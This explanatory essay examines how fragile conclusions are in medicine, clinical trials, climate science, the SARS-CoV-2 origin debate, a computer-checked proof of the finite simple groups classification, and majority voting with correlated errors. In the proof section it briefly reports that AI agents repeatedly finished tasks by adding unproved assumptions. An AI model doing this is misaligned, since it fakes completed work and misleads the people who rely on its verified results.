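Treating is the better choice only when the probability of disease is above p*. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with chemotherapy for a suspicious lesion in the lung. Malaria can kill quickly, so a doctor may treat it even when it is not very probable. Chemotherapy is so toxic that the doctor will want to be nearly certain of cancer before giving it.

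Suppose the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease is nine times the harm of treating one who doesn't. The threshold is then 0.10. A doctor who puts the probability of disease at 0.30 should treat, and would still be right to treat if the true probability were 0.20. If the estimate is 0.12 and is also ten points too high, the true probability is 0.02 and the doctor should not treat. On the log-odds scale, 0.30 is almost six decibans above the threshold and 0.12 is less than one deciban above it.

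The threshold is also an estimate. The rule is equivalent to treating if the odds of disease exceed H/B, so overestimating the benefit by a factor of two has the same effect as overestimating the odds by a factor of two. If the benefit is really 4.5, the threshold rises to 0.18. The patient at 0.30 should still have the treatment, but the patient at 0.12 should not.

### What a wrong choice costs

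Verdicts near the threshold are fragile, but mistakes there are cheap. Substituting the formula for p* into the expected gain from treating gives

pB − (1−p)H = (p − p*)(H + B)

The expected loss from a wrong choice is therefore |p − p*| × (H + B), where p is the true probability. In the example, H + B is 10. If a doctor treats a patient whose estimated probability is 0.12 but whose true probability is 0.08, the expected loss is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, a fifth of the harm from one unnecessary treatment. The expected loss from failing to treat a patient whose true probability is 0.30 is ten times as large.

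The formula also implies that an error of e in the probability causes an expected loss of at most e × (H + B). The error changes the decision only if the threshold lies between the estimate and the true probability, and in that case the true probability is within e of the threshold. In the example, a five-point error causes an expected loss of at most half the harm of an unnecessary treatment.

The limit is reassuring only when the errors are small. An estimate of 0.08 is close to the threshold, but if the true probability is 0.40, withholding treatment loses 3 units of expected benefit. Even a small error can matter when the stakes are high enough. If the benefit is 999 times the harm, the threshold is 0.001, and an error of one percentage point can do as much harm as ten unnecessary treatments. These losses are also averages over patients with the same probability of disease. About one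 in twelve patients at 0.08 has the disease and loses the full benefit of 9 if the doctor withholds treatment.

A court deciding a case near its threshold is in a similar position if it, too, cares only about the expected harm from its mistakes. Small errors can reverse its verdict only when, on the available evidence, both possible verdicts carry almost the same expected harm.

### A positive screening test

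Most people in a screening programme do not have the disease it looks for, so even a small false-positive rate can strongly affect the results. Suppose 1 per cent of the people tested have the disease. The test detects 90 per cent of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95 per cent of the people without the disease (its specificity).

Among 10,000 people, 100 have the disease and 90 of these test positive. Of the 9,900 without it, 495 also test positive. So 90 of the 585 positive results, or 15 per cent, are correct. If the specificity were 98 per cent instead of 95, there would be 198 false positives, and 31 per cent of positive results would be correct.

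| Change to one input | Chance that a positive result is true |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Specificity 98% instead of 95% | 31% |
| Sensitivity 93% instead of 90% | 16% |
| Prevalence 0.5% instead of 1% | 8% |

Raising the specificity by three points doubles the probability of disease after a positive result, while raising the sensitivity by three points hardly changes it. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. The higher specificity cuts the false-positive rate from 5 to 2 per cent, which multiplies the ratio by 2.5, whereas the higher sensitivity multiplies it by only 1.03.

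Whether these differences affect the patient depends on the probability threshold for the next step. If a biopsy is worthwhile above a probability of 10 per cent, the doctor should order one at either specificity. Lowering the prevalence by only half a percentage point, from 1 to 0.5 per cent, changes that decision.

### How far off doctors' estimates are

Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, measured real errors rather than the hypothetical or computer-generated ones discussed so far. They gave four short case descriptions to 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care, about half of whom were doctors still in training. A panel of physicians worked out the correct ranges from published studies. The table compares these ranges with the median answers, in per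 cent.

| Suspected condition | Before the test: evidence | Before the test: estimate | After a positive test: evidence | After a positive test: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42 | 80 | 46–65 | 95 |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3 | 5 | 3–9 | 50 |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 1–4.4 | 10 | 2–11 | 70 |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1 | 20 | 0–8.3 | 80 |

Every median estimate is too high. For breast cancer before a mammogram, the error is about 13 decibans, far more than the roughly two decibans that had very little effect on accuracy in Oniśko and Druzdzel's networks. These errors are also all in the same direction, unlike most of the noise in the experiments.

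Most of the error came from the starting probabilities. Morgan and colleagues compared each person's estimates before and after a test to calculate the likelihood ratio that the person had implicitly used. The median ratio for a positive urine culture was 9, matching the literature. For a positive exercise test of the heart it was 21, though the true figure is between 2 and 2.7. The median respondent did not lower their estimate of the probability of cancer after a negative mammogram.

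One of their questions was almost the same as the screening example. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it has a sensitivity of 100 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. A person who tests positive has a 2 per cent chance of having the disease, but the median answer was 95 per cent. That answer is off by about 30 decibans, an error that seemed absurdly large when Henrion and colleagues added it to a network's inputs. Respondents probably confused the chance that a healthy person tests negative with the chance that a person who tests positive is ill, much as the prosecutor did in the Collins case.

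It is harder to say how many patients these errors harm. After a negative chest X-ray, 73 per cent of respondents would still have given antibiotics for pneumonia, when its true probability was 10 to 19 per cent. If the threshold for antibiotics is 10 per cent, they would have been right to do so, even though their median estimate of 50 per cent was far too high. If the benefit of treating pneumonia is only three times the harm of an unnecessary course of antibiotics, the threshold is 25 per cent, and treating a patient whose probability is 15 per cent does an expected net harm of 0.4 times that of an unnecessary course.

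Overestimating the probability matters more in the urinary case. The patient had foul-smelling urine but no pain, and even after a positive culture the probability of infection was at most 8.3 per cent. Yet 71 per cent of respondents would have prescribed antibiotics. Most such patients have nothing to gain from the drug. The loss for each of them may be small, but it does not average out, because doctors who overestimate the probability of disease will make the same mistake with the next patient. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, also warns that a false diagnosis can lead doctors to miss the real cause of the symptoms.

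These were survey answers rather than treatment decisions, and Morgan and colleagues suspect that many practitioners do not think in probabilities. A doctor may have learned from colleagues and guidelines when to prescribe antibiotics, and produced a number only because the survey required one. In that case, the poor estimates are weaker evidence about the quality of treatment than they appear. They still suggest that anyone who bases a decision on doctors' stated probabilities should allow for errors much larger than a deciban or two.

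### What a better number would be worth

Analysts often test a medical decision by varying its inputs and counting how often the preferred treatment changes. This count can mislead because it leaves out how much a wrong choice would harm patients. The preferred treatment may change often with almost no effect on patients, and even a rare change can have serious consequences.

The expected value of perfect information combines the two. It is the average improvement in the outcome if the doctor could learn the true value of an uncertain number before deciding. Suppose the benefit is again 9, the harm 1 and the threshold 0.10, and the doctor's estimate of 0.12 is the average of two studies. One implies a probability of 0.05 and the other 0.19, and the doctor thinks each is equally likely to be right. Treating every patient gains 0.2 on average. A doctor who knew which study was right would not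 treat if it were the first, gaining nothing, and would treat if it were the second, gaining 0.9. The average gain would then be 0.45, so the expected value of perfect information is 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25. The next table adds other cases.

| Possible true probabilities | Average | Chance that knowing changes the decision | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or 0.19, equally likely | 0.12 | 50% | 0.25 |
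| 0.09 or 0.15, equally likely | 0.12 | 50% | 0.05 |
| 0 (one time in ten) or 0.33 | 0.30 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 0.20 or 0.40, equally likely | 0.30 | 0% | 0 |

The decisions in the first two rows are equally likely to change, but the information is worth five times as much in the first. The third decision changes in only one case in ten, yet settling it is worth twice as much as settling the second. (All these figures are for learning the right probability. A perfect test that showed which patients had the disease would be worth more, 0.88 for a patient at 0.12.)

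James Felli and Gordon Hazen argued for this measure in 1998, in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*. They re-examined three decision problems from the medical literature and compared it with measures based only on how likely the decision is to change. They argued that those measures can greatly exaggerate how sensitive a decision is, because the resulting changes in outcome were often small. Their argument assumes that the analyst can assign a sensible probability to each possible value of an input. If the true value lies outside the range the analyst considered, the calculated value of information will be too low, and it may be zero even when the decision is wrong.

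Cost-effectiveness analysis compares the health a treatment buys with its price. Suppose a health service will pay up to £20,000 for an additional year of healthy life. A new drug costs £9,500 more per patient than the old one and is expected to add half a healthy year. That is £19,000 per healthy year, so the service should buy it. If the drug adds only 0.45 of a year, the price per healthy year rises to about £21,100 and the service should refuse. A 10 per cent error in the benefit therefore changes the decision, but buying the drug by mistake loses the equivalent of only £500 per patient, although these losses add up across many patients.

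Now suppose the true benefit is equally likely to be 0.45 or 0.55 of a year. Buying the drug without knowing which is true gains an average of £500 per patient. If the service knew, it would gain £1,500 per patient in the better case and refuse the drug in the worse one, for an average of £750. The information is therefore worth £250 per patient, or £12.5 million if 50,000 people are going to need the drug, and a clinical trial that could settle the question for less would be a good investment.

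## Scientific findings and mathematical proofs: pooled evidence and necessary steps

The results of clinical trials can be fragile too. Suppose that 1 of 100 patients taking a new drug dies, compared with 9 of 100 taking the old one. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, gives a p-value of 0.018. This is below 0.05, the threshold researchers usually use for statistical significance. One more death among the patients on the new drug would raise the p-value to 0.058, and the result would no longer be significant.

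### How many patients a result depends on

The fragility index is the number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for a significant result to lose its significance. Walsh and colleagues set out the usual method in *The Statistical Significance of Randomized Controlled Trial Results Is Frequently Fragile* (2014). In the group with fewer events (deaths, for instance), they recounted one survivor at a time as a death and repeated Fisher's test until the p-value reached 0.05. The imaginary trial, with a p-value of 0.018, has an index of 1. A trial with 300 deaths among 6,000 patients and 360 among another 6,000 has the same p-value but an index of 10.

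Real trials often have a low index. In surgery for inflammatory bowel disease, *A systematic review of the methodological quality of randomised trials* found a median index of 3 among five trials with significant main results. For another five without significant results, the median reverse index, the number of changed outcomes that would make a result significant, was 4. *Recurring low statistical robustness in orthopaedic surgery* reviews 84 studies of the index, and the typical value was 3 across the 18 that reported a median for a surgical subspecialty. Earlier, Walsh and colleagues found a median of 8 across 399 trials from leading medical journals. In 53 per cent of those trials, the number of patients the researchers had lost track of was greater than the index, so the missing outcomes alone could have decided whether the result was significant.

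A low index does not mean that anyone designed the trial badly. Suppose that events are rare and the two groups are the same size. If m is the total number of events and d is the difference between the groups, the test statistic is roughly z = d/√m, and a significant result needs z to be above 1.96. Each changed outcome reduces d by one and hardly affects √m, which gives

fragility index ≈ (z − 1.96)√m

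Researchers often plan a trial to have an 80 per cent chance of a significant result if the drug works as well as they hope. The expected z is then 2.8, and with 100 events the fragility index would be about 8. The trials that Walsh and colleagues examined had a median of 112 events, so their median index of 8 is about what competent planning would produce.

The formula also explains one of the criticisms listed in *Nonattainability of the Fragility Index*, that the index may add little to the p-value. Another criticism is that the index, as a raw count, ignores the size of the trial. Some researchers therefore divide the index by the number of patients, as *How Robust is the Evidence for Prehabilitation in Cancer Surgery?* does. This reverses the order of the two imaginary trials, because the result is 0.5 per cent for the small one and 0.08 per cent for the large one. The index also does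 not exist for some trials. If 10 of 20 patients die in one group and 30 of 200 in the other, the smaller group has fewer deaths but a higher death rate, so adding deaths to it only widens the gap between the rates.

The threshold of 0.05 is also a convention. In the small trial, one more death on the new drug would have made the count 2 deaths against 9, which is still fairly good evidence for the drug. The index measures how easily a result loses the label "significant", and a doctor weighing benefits against harms has little reason to care about that label.

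### A finding that depends on one trial

A meta-analysis pools the results of several studies, so it should depend less on any one patient, but it may still depend on one study. Analysts check this with a leave-one-out test, repeating the calculation with each study omitted in turn.

Magnesium treatment for heart attacks is a well-known example. In 1991 Teo and colleagues pooled seven small trials, in which 25 of 657 patients died with magnesium and 53 of 644 died without it. In LIMIT-2, a British trial reported the next year, 90 of 1,159 patients died with magnesium and 118 of 1,157 without it. In ISIS-4, a trial of 58,050 patients reported in 1995, 2,216 of 29,011 died with magnesium and 2,103 of 29,039 without it. The table treats the seven small trials as one study and weights each study by its precision.

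| Studies in the calculation | Odds of death with magnesium | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3% higher | 3% lower to 9% higher |
| All but the seven small trials | 4% higher | 2% lower to 11% higher |
| All but LIMIT-2 | 4% higher | 2% lower to 11% higher |
| All but ISIS-4 | 35% lower | 49% lower to 17% lower |

The pooled result fails the leave-one-out test, since without ISIS-4 magnesium looks like a life-saving drug. But ISIS-4 had sixteen times as many patients as the other trials combined, and a careful reader would trust it over them. The test identifies the study that needs the closest scrutiny, but it can't show whether that study is wrong. Some cardiologists objected that ISIS-4 had given magnesium too late to help. In 2002 the MAGIC trial, which enrolled about 6,200 patients and gave magnesium early, found no benefit either.

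The result also depends on the method. A random-effects analysis assumes that the true effect varies between trials, so it gives small trials much more weight. With the same data, it changes the estimate from a 3 per cent increase in the odds of death to a 26 per cent reduction, with an interval from a 52 per cent reduction to a 16 per cent increase.

### Many teams and one dataset

Most papers report one main analysis, and readers rarely learn what another competent analyst would have found. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues took one claim from each of a sample of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts independently reanalyse the original data. Only 34 per cent of the reanalyses produced an effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one. But 74 per cent reached the same conclusion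 as the original study, 24 per cent found no effect or an inconclusive one, and 2 per cent found the opposite effect.

The size of an effect is evidently much less stable than its direction. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn et al., 2018), an older and better-known experiment, found the same pattern when it asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not, but 27 of the 29 estimates were above 1. Someone who saw only one of these analyses might have concluded that skin colour makes no difference, or that it nearly triples the odds of a red card.

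In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of such differences. Each of 146 teams estimated the effect of an American immigration programme on full-time employment three times, under increasingly strict instructions. The middle half of the estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points when teams could choose their own approach. The span rose to 4.0 points when everyone had to use the same research design, largely because some teams did not follow it properly, and fell to 2.4 points once the organisers also supplied cleaned data. Decisions about which people to include and how to code their answers, which papers often cover in a sentence or two, therefore seem to matter at least as much as the choice of statistical model.

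Some of this variation reflects mistakes by the teams rather than reasonable disagreement. The results also depend on which questions the organisers choose. The red-card question was contentious from the start, so the sample of 100 studies is a better guide to ordinary research. It suggests that about one conclusion in four would change if a different analyst did the work.

### Three estimates of climate sensitivity

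Climate sensitivity is the long-term warming that would follow a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C. *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) narrowed the range by combining three lines of evidence: the physics of clouds and other feedback processes, the warming since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past.

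The lines of evidence share a simple equation. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4.0 watts of extra heat per square metre. The Earth warms until it radiates that much more into space, so the sensitivity is 4.0 divided by λ, the extra heat lost per degree of warming. From the physics of feedbacks, Sherwood and colleagues estimated λ at 1.30, with a standard deviation of 0.44. That gives a sensitivity of 3.1 K, but raising or lowering λ by one standard deviation changes it to 2.3 or 4.7 K.

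Pooling helps a great deal. As a simplification, suppose that all three lines of evidence gave independent estimates of λ at 1.30, each with a standard deviation of 0.44. Their average would have a standard deviation of 0.44/√3, or 0.25, which narrows the range for the sensitivity to 2.6 to 3.8 K. If one estimate were worthless, the other two would still give a range of 2.5 to 4.0 K. If one were off by a full standard deviation, the central estimate of 3.1 K would shift to about 2.8 or 3.5 K.

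The full calculation by Sherwood and colleagues gave a similar answer, with a 66 per cent range of 2.6 to 3.9 K and a 90 per cent range of 2.3 to 4.7 K. They then repeated it with different prior beliefs and with allowances for uncertainties that are hard to quantify. The 66 per cent range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 K, and the 90 per cent range within 2.0 to 5.7 K. Low values are hard to defend because all three lines of evidence count against values below 2 K. The case against high values depends more on one fact, how much the Earth cooled during the last ice age.

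The central estimate looks robust in these tests, but the estimated chance of extreme warming is less so. The probability of a sensitivity above 4.5 K rises from a little over 5 per cent in the main calculation to about 17 per cent in the least favourable test. Someone planning sea defences for the worst case might care more about that threefold change than about the narrow central range.

Later work tests the assessment better than the original team could have. In *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* (2024), Cooper and colleagues revised the evidence from the last ice age to account for where the cooling occurred, and left the other lines of evidence alone. The correction was substantial, but the median fell only from 3.1 to 2.9 K, and the 66 per cent range became 2.4 to 3.5 K. In *Objectively combining climate sensitivity evidence* (2022), Nicholas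 Lewis kept the equations but changed the statistical method and many of the inputs. His median was 2.16 K, and his 66 per cent range of 1.75 to 2.7 K barely overlaps the original. Climate scientists will have to judge whether his choices are better, but the two results show that the assessment withstands a correction to one line of evidence much more easily than many changes in the same direction. Errors shared by several lines are therefore especially dangerous.

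### The origin of SARS-CoV-2

Multiple lines of evidence do not guarantee a stable answer. People still disagree about whether SARS-CoV-2 first infected humans through animals, perhaps at a market in Wuhan, or through a research-related accident. Several analysts have approached the question by multiplying prior odds by likelihood ratios.

Pekar and colleagues (2022), in *The molecular epidemiology of multiple zoonotic origins of SARS-CoV-2*, asked whether the virus had entered the human population once or at least twice. The earliest known genomes form two lineages that differ by two mutations. Pekar and colleagues simulated epidemics, compared their family trees with the real one, and reported a Bayes factor (a likelihood ratio between two hypotheses) of about 60 in favour of two introductions. After an outside reader found errors in the code, *Science* published a correction that reduced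 the Bayes factor to about 4.3. For someone who began with even odds, the probability of two introductions drops from 0.98 to 0.81.

The effect on the origin question is smaller, because the number of introductions is only one step towards an answer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that two introductions have a probability of 0.50 if the virus came from animals at a market and 0.05 if it came from a laboratory. The likelihood ratio in favour of animals is then

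(0.50 × 60 + 0.50) / (0.05 × 60 + 0.95) = 7.7

Replacing the Bayes factor of 60 with 4.3 gives 2.3, so a fourteenfold correction changes the odds on the origin by a factor of just over three. Someone who thought two introductions were equally likely under both hypotheses would not need to change those odds.

Analysts' totals are much further apart. Steven Quay (2021) began with a probability of about 1 per cent for a laboratory origin and ended at 99.8 per cent. In 2024 both judges of a $100,000 wager on the question decided in favour of an animal origin. Scott Alexander (2024), writing about the wager in *Practically-A-Book Review*, compared six people's final odds and found that they spanned 23 orders of magnitude.

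Modest disagreements about individual likelihood ratios can produce enormous gaps. If two analysts differ by a factor of four in the same direction on each of twelve likelihood ratios, their combined ratios differ by a factor of 4^12, or almost 17 million. If the direction of each difference were random, the typical gap would be a factor of about 120. In practice, the differences tend to run in the same direction, because an analyst who doubts one argument for a laboratory origin often doubts the others, and the same holds for arguments for an animal origin.

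Some of the individual ratios are also very hard to estimate, because they depend on the probabilities of single events in situations that nobody can repeat. For example, many of the first known patients had links to one market. How surprising that would be if the virus came from a laboratory depends on how often an outbreak that began elsewhere in the city would first be detected in such a place. If this would happen one time in a thousand, the market cases are powerful evidence for an animal origin, but if it would happen one time in five, they are weak evidence. Arguments for a laboratory origin have the same problem. The outbreak began in a city with a major centre for coronavirus research, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely a natural outbreak was to begin there.

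Extreme likelihood ratios also need the correction used for laboratory error in DNA cases. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the reasoning behind a ratio of 10,000 is wrong and the evidence was bound to appear anyway, the ratio falls to 99. An analyst who applies this correction throughout will get much less extreme odds than one who never does.

Climate scientists combine evidence by the same rule. Their answers differ less because each line of evidence estimates the same physical quantity, and measurements limit how wrong any estimate can plausibly be.

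### Errors in a 15,000-page proof

A mathematical proof is formally as fragile as an argument can be, because every step is necessary and a single false step keeps the proof from establishing its conclusion.

The classification of finite simple groups is the longest proof written by humans. Groups describe symmetry, such as the 24 ways of rotating a cube so that it looks the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem gives a complete list of them, made up of 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles, totaling some 15,000 pages. Mathematicians could not realistically check all of it themselves, and in *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker use the classification to study the roles of trust and consensus in mathematicians' work.

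In October 2026 the company Axiom Math published the first complete computer-checked version of the proof. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which took 24 days to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. The theorem is true, but they found many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong entries in tables and missing assumptions, but 34 were serious enough to need particular attention.

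That is about one notable problem for every 440 pages. If such problems occur independently at that rate, the chance that a 15,000-page proof has none is e^−34, or about 2 in a million billion. Hardly anyone should have believed the classification if one false subclaim is enough to overturn it, as in the ten-step argument.

The worst problem was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps show that nothing is missing from the list. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem is true but its 1986 proof relied on a false assertion. According to 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), John Walter had assumed that a certain operation on groups in a particular family always leads to other groups in that family. The agents found a counterexample that starts from the group PSL₂(49) and leads to PSL₂(7), which is outside the family. After consulting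 two experts on the classification, Axiom's team found another route, using an idea from 1976 and a new theorem that the agents proved. The company's mathematicians later found a shorter route that does not need the new theorem.

Another repair was to a lemma, a minor theorem used to prove a larger one, in a book by Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith. The lemma stated that two quantities are equal. The agents found a group for which one is 1 when the equation requires it to be 2. Changing the equation to an inequality made the lemma true, but a later argument had used the equation, so the team extended an earlier argument to cover the cases the lemma no longer handled.

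Other projects have found similar errors. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a separate effort to formalise theorems from the classification. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that this effort found conflicting definitions in two standard sources, as well as wrong symbols and subscripts. One of the project's proofs contains 30,298 mathematical statements with 186,187 connections between them, and its longest chain of dependence has 458 levels. In an exchange with Paulson, who also works with another proof-checking program, Isabelle, Eberl said it was at most a slight exaggeration that formalising any substantial proof will uncover mistakes or gaps. In one case he knew of, the only remedy was to prove a stronger result by a much more complicated argument. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem may have fewer errors. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem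 formalize?*, compared selected parts of a Lean proof with the original papers and established no mathematical error in either, though this does not rule out errors elsewhere.

People must still judge whether the statement Lean has checked is the one they meant. Early in Axiom's project, agents repeatedly finished a task by adding an unproved assumption, and the company had to delete tens of thousands of lines. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that the final statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial code, including the definitions of the sporadic groups. Its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded, because omitting a group or defining one wrongly would probably have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

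### Why an error in a proof is usually repairable

A theorem survives an error in its proof if someone can repair the error, so the important number is the probability that an error is beyond repair, not the low probability that the proof is error-free. If this probability is f for each of 34 independent errors, the chance that all of them are repairable is (1−f)^34.

| Chance that an error is beyond repair | Chance that all 34 are repairable |
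|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 71% |
| 1 in 50 | 50% |
| 1 in 20 | 17% |

The argument is no longer hopeless, but it is still sensitive to f, which nobody has measured well. Axiom's success gives only a rough limit on f. Even if one such error in fifty were irreparable, a project like this would have had an even chance of finding no irreparable errors among 34. Axiom's project is also a favourable case, since people are more likely to formalise a famous theorem that experts have relied on for decades than an obscure one.

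There are good reasons to think f is small. Mathematicians often state more than a proof needs, as Aschbacher and Smith did when they wrote an equation where an inequality was nearly enough. There may also be other ways to reach the same result. The Unbalanced Group Theorem has at least two routes around Walter's mistake, so the truth of the classification never depended on his assertion, even though his proof did. Any one of several arguments would do for that step, although it looked like one of the ten necessary subclaims in the earlier examples.

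Mathematicians also have evidence for a theorem apart from its proof. They test it on examples and use it to derive results that they can check separately. By 2026, researchers had used the classification for more than forty years without finding a contradiction. This pooled evidence cannot replace a proof, but it supports the theorem even when a necessary step in the proof is broken. It makes a mistake in the proof more likely to be a flaw in the writing than a sign that the theorem is false.

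Errors and gaps in a proof can take decades to repair. When Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification of finite simple groups was complete, the part on quasithin groups still had a gap. Aschbacher and Smith closed it in 2004 with a proof of 1,221 pages. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error in 1890. Mathematicians did not have a correct proof until 1976, so anyone who had relied on the theorem before then was right partly by luck.

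Some flawed proofs reach false conclusions. In 1991 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a theorem about the shapes of abstract spaces, and in 1998 Carlos Simpson produced a counterexample to it. Voevodsky accepted that the theorem was false only in 2013, because Simpson had not identified the faulty step in the proof. The error probably lasted so long partly because few people had tested the result independently.

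New results have had no time to gather outside support. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on unsolved mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of one wrong sign. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Xena notes that none of the three came with Lean code. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts and said it withdraws a paper only if it cannot repair it. These figures don't give a reliable estimate of f, because some of the 14 revisions only clarified assumptions or updated a reference, and a day is very little time to look for a repair. The three withdrawn theorems may still be true.

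A repair may also change the theorem itself. In *Nonsolvable finite groups all of whose local subgroups are solvable, VI*, John Thompson (1974) admitted that he had overlooked a group in his earlier work on part of the classification. His main theorem had, strictly speaking, been false, but he only needed to add one entry to its list. This made little difference to most mathematicians who used the theorem, but anyone whose own proof went through the list one group at a time had another case to check.

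## When the pieces of evidence share a mistake

John von Neumann encountered the problem of shared errors in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), when he asked how to build a reliable computer from parts that sometimes fail.

### Voting among unreliable parts

His method runs three copies of a machine on the same input and passes their outputs to a component that reports whichever result at least two of them gave. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the probability that at least two are wrong is 3η² − 2η³. Copies that are wrong 10 per cent of the time produce a wrong majority only 2.8 per cent of the time.

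The component that counts the votes can also fail. If it fails 8 per cent of the time, repeated rounds of voting hold the error rate at about 11 per cent. If it fails a sixth of the time or more, the error rate approaches one half, at which point the output carries no information about the input.

Von Neumann explicitly assumed independence and designed his machines to preserve it. When the output of one vote splits into three wires, all three carry the same signal. If they fed the same component in the next round, a single mistake would make all three of its inputs wrong. He therefore scrambled the wires so that each component received signals with different histories. Without independence, the best upper limit he gave on the error was more than three times that of the inputs, so the limit grew with every round.

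More votes help enormously if the errors are independent. In an interview for Web of Stories, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann recalled trying to prove that even parts barely better than a coin toss would give an exponential improvement. For k votes that are each wrong with probability p, below one half, the reason is simple. There are 2^k possible combinations of right and wrong votes, and any particular combination with a wrong majority has a probability of at most (p(1−p))^(k/2). The chance of a wrong majority is therefore at most

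(2√(p(1−p)))^k

When p is 0.1, this limit is 0.6^k, so each additional vote cuts it by 40 per cent. The actual chance of failure is about 3 in 10,000 for the eleven votes in the earlier example and about 1 in 10²⁴ for 101 votes.

### What correlated votes are worth

Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two votes. The probability that both votes are wrong is p² + r p(1−p). This equals p² if the errors are independent (r = 0) and p if the two votes are always wrong together (r = 1).

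The share of votes that are wrong varies from question to question. With independent votes its variance is p(1−p)/k, and correlation multiplies this by 1 + (k−1)r. By this measure, k correlated votes are worth only

k / (1 + (k−1)r)

independent ones. If r is 0.01, a hundred votes are worth 50 and a thousand are worth 91, but no number of votes is worth more than 100.

A correlation this small is hard to notice. Two voters who are each wrong 10 per cent of the time will both be wrong on about 100 questions in 10,000 if their errors are independent, and on about 109 if their errors have a correlation of 0.01. Telling this difference from chance would take roughly 50,000 questions with known answers.

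The effective number of votes can be a very poor guide to how often the majority is wrong. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, an August 2026 forum post by a self-described beginner, gives an extreme example. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all the votes rest on the same false assumption and are all wrong, and that otherwise they are all right. Each vote is still wrong 10 per cent of the time, so checking votes one by one reveals nothing unusual. The majority is also wrong 10 per cent of the time, however many votes there are.

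### The worst case for a large majority

The post also gives a limit on the failure rate of a large majority when only p and r are known. Let S be the share of votes that are wrong. Its average is p, and with very many votes its variance is close to v = r p(1−p). The majority fails when S reaches one half, which is a = 1/2 − p above the average. For any positive number t, the quantity (S − p + t)²/(a + t)² is at least 1 whenever the majority fails, and it is never negative. Its average, (v + t²)/(a + t)², is therefore at least as large as the probability of failure. The choice of t that makes this average smallest is v/a, which gives

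probability of failure ≤ v / (v + (1/2 − p)²)

With p and r both at 0.1, v is 0.009 and the limit is 5.3 per cent. A panel can come arbitrarily close to this limit. To do so, each vote would have to be very slightly more likely to be wrong than right on 5.3 per cent of questions, and wrong about 7.75 per cent of the time on the others. A set of questions with a few that mislead nearly everyone would look much like this.

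The limit is tight, meaning that some panel reaches it, only if r is at most (1/2 − p)/(1 − p), or 0.44 when p is 0.1, although the post calls it tight without this condition. At a higher correlation, a panel that reached the limit would need a negative error rate on the ordinary questions. The true worst case is then p + 2p(1−p)(1−r). This is the average of 3S − 2S², and it bounds the failure rate because 3S − 2S² is also never negative and is at least 1 whenever the majority fails. The next table compares the limit with the true worst case for votes that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time.

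| Correlation | Most independent votes the panel can be worth | Limit in the forum post | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.44 | 2.3 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 28% | 15% |
| 1 | 1 | 36% | 10% |

The post's example, in which all the votes fail together, belongs in the last row. The post's formula gives more than three times the true figure there, though it is still a valid upper limit. The table shows that the post is wrong to present this example as the most dangerous kind of panel. The worst case peaks at a correlation of 0.44, and anywhere between about 0.2 and 1 a large majority can be wrong more often than a single vote.

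Few panels will be this bad. If the error rate varied smoothly between questions, following a beta distribution with p and r still at 0.1, the majority vote of a large panel would be wrong only about 0.3 per cent of the time. Someone who had measured only p and r could not tell this panel from the earlier one, although the earlier one fails about eighteen times as often.

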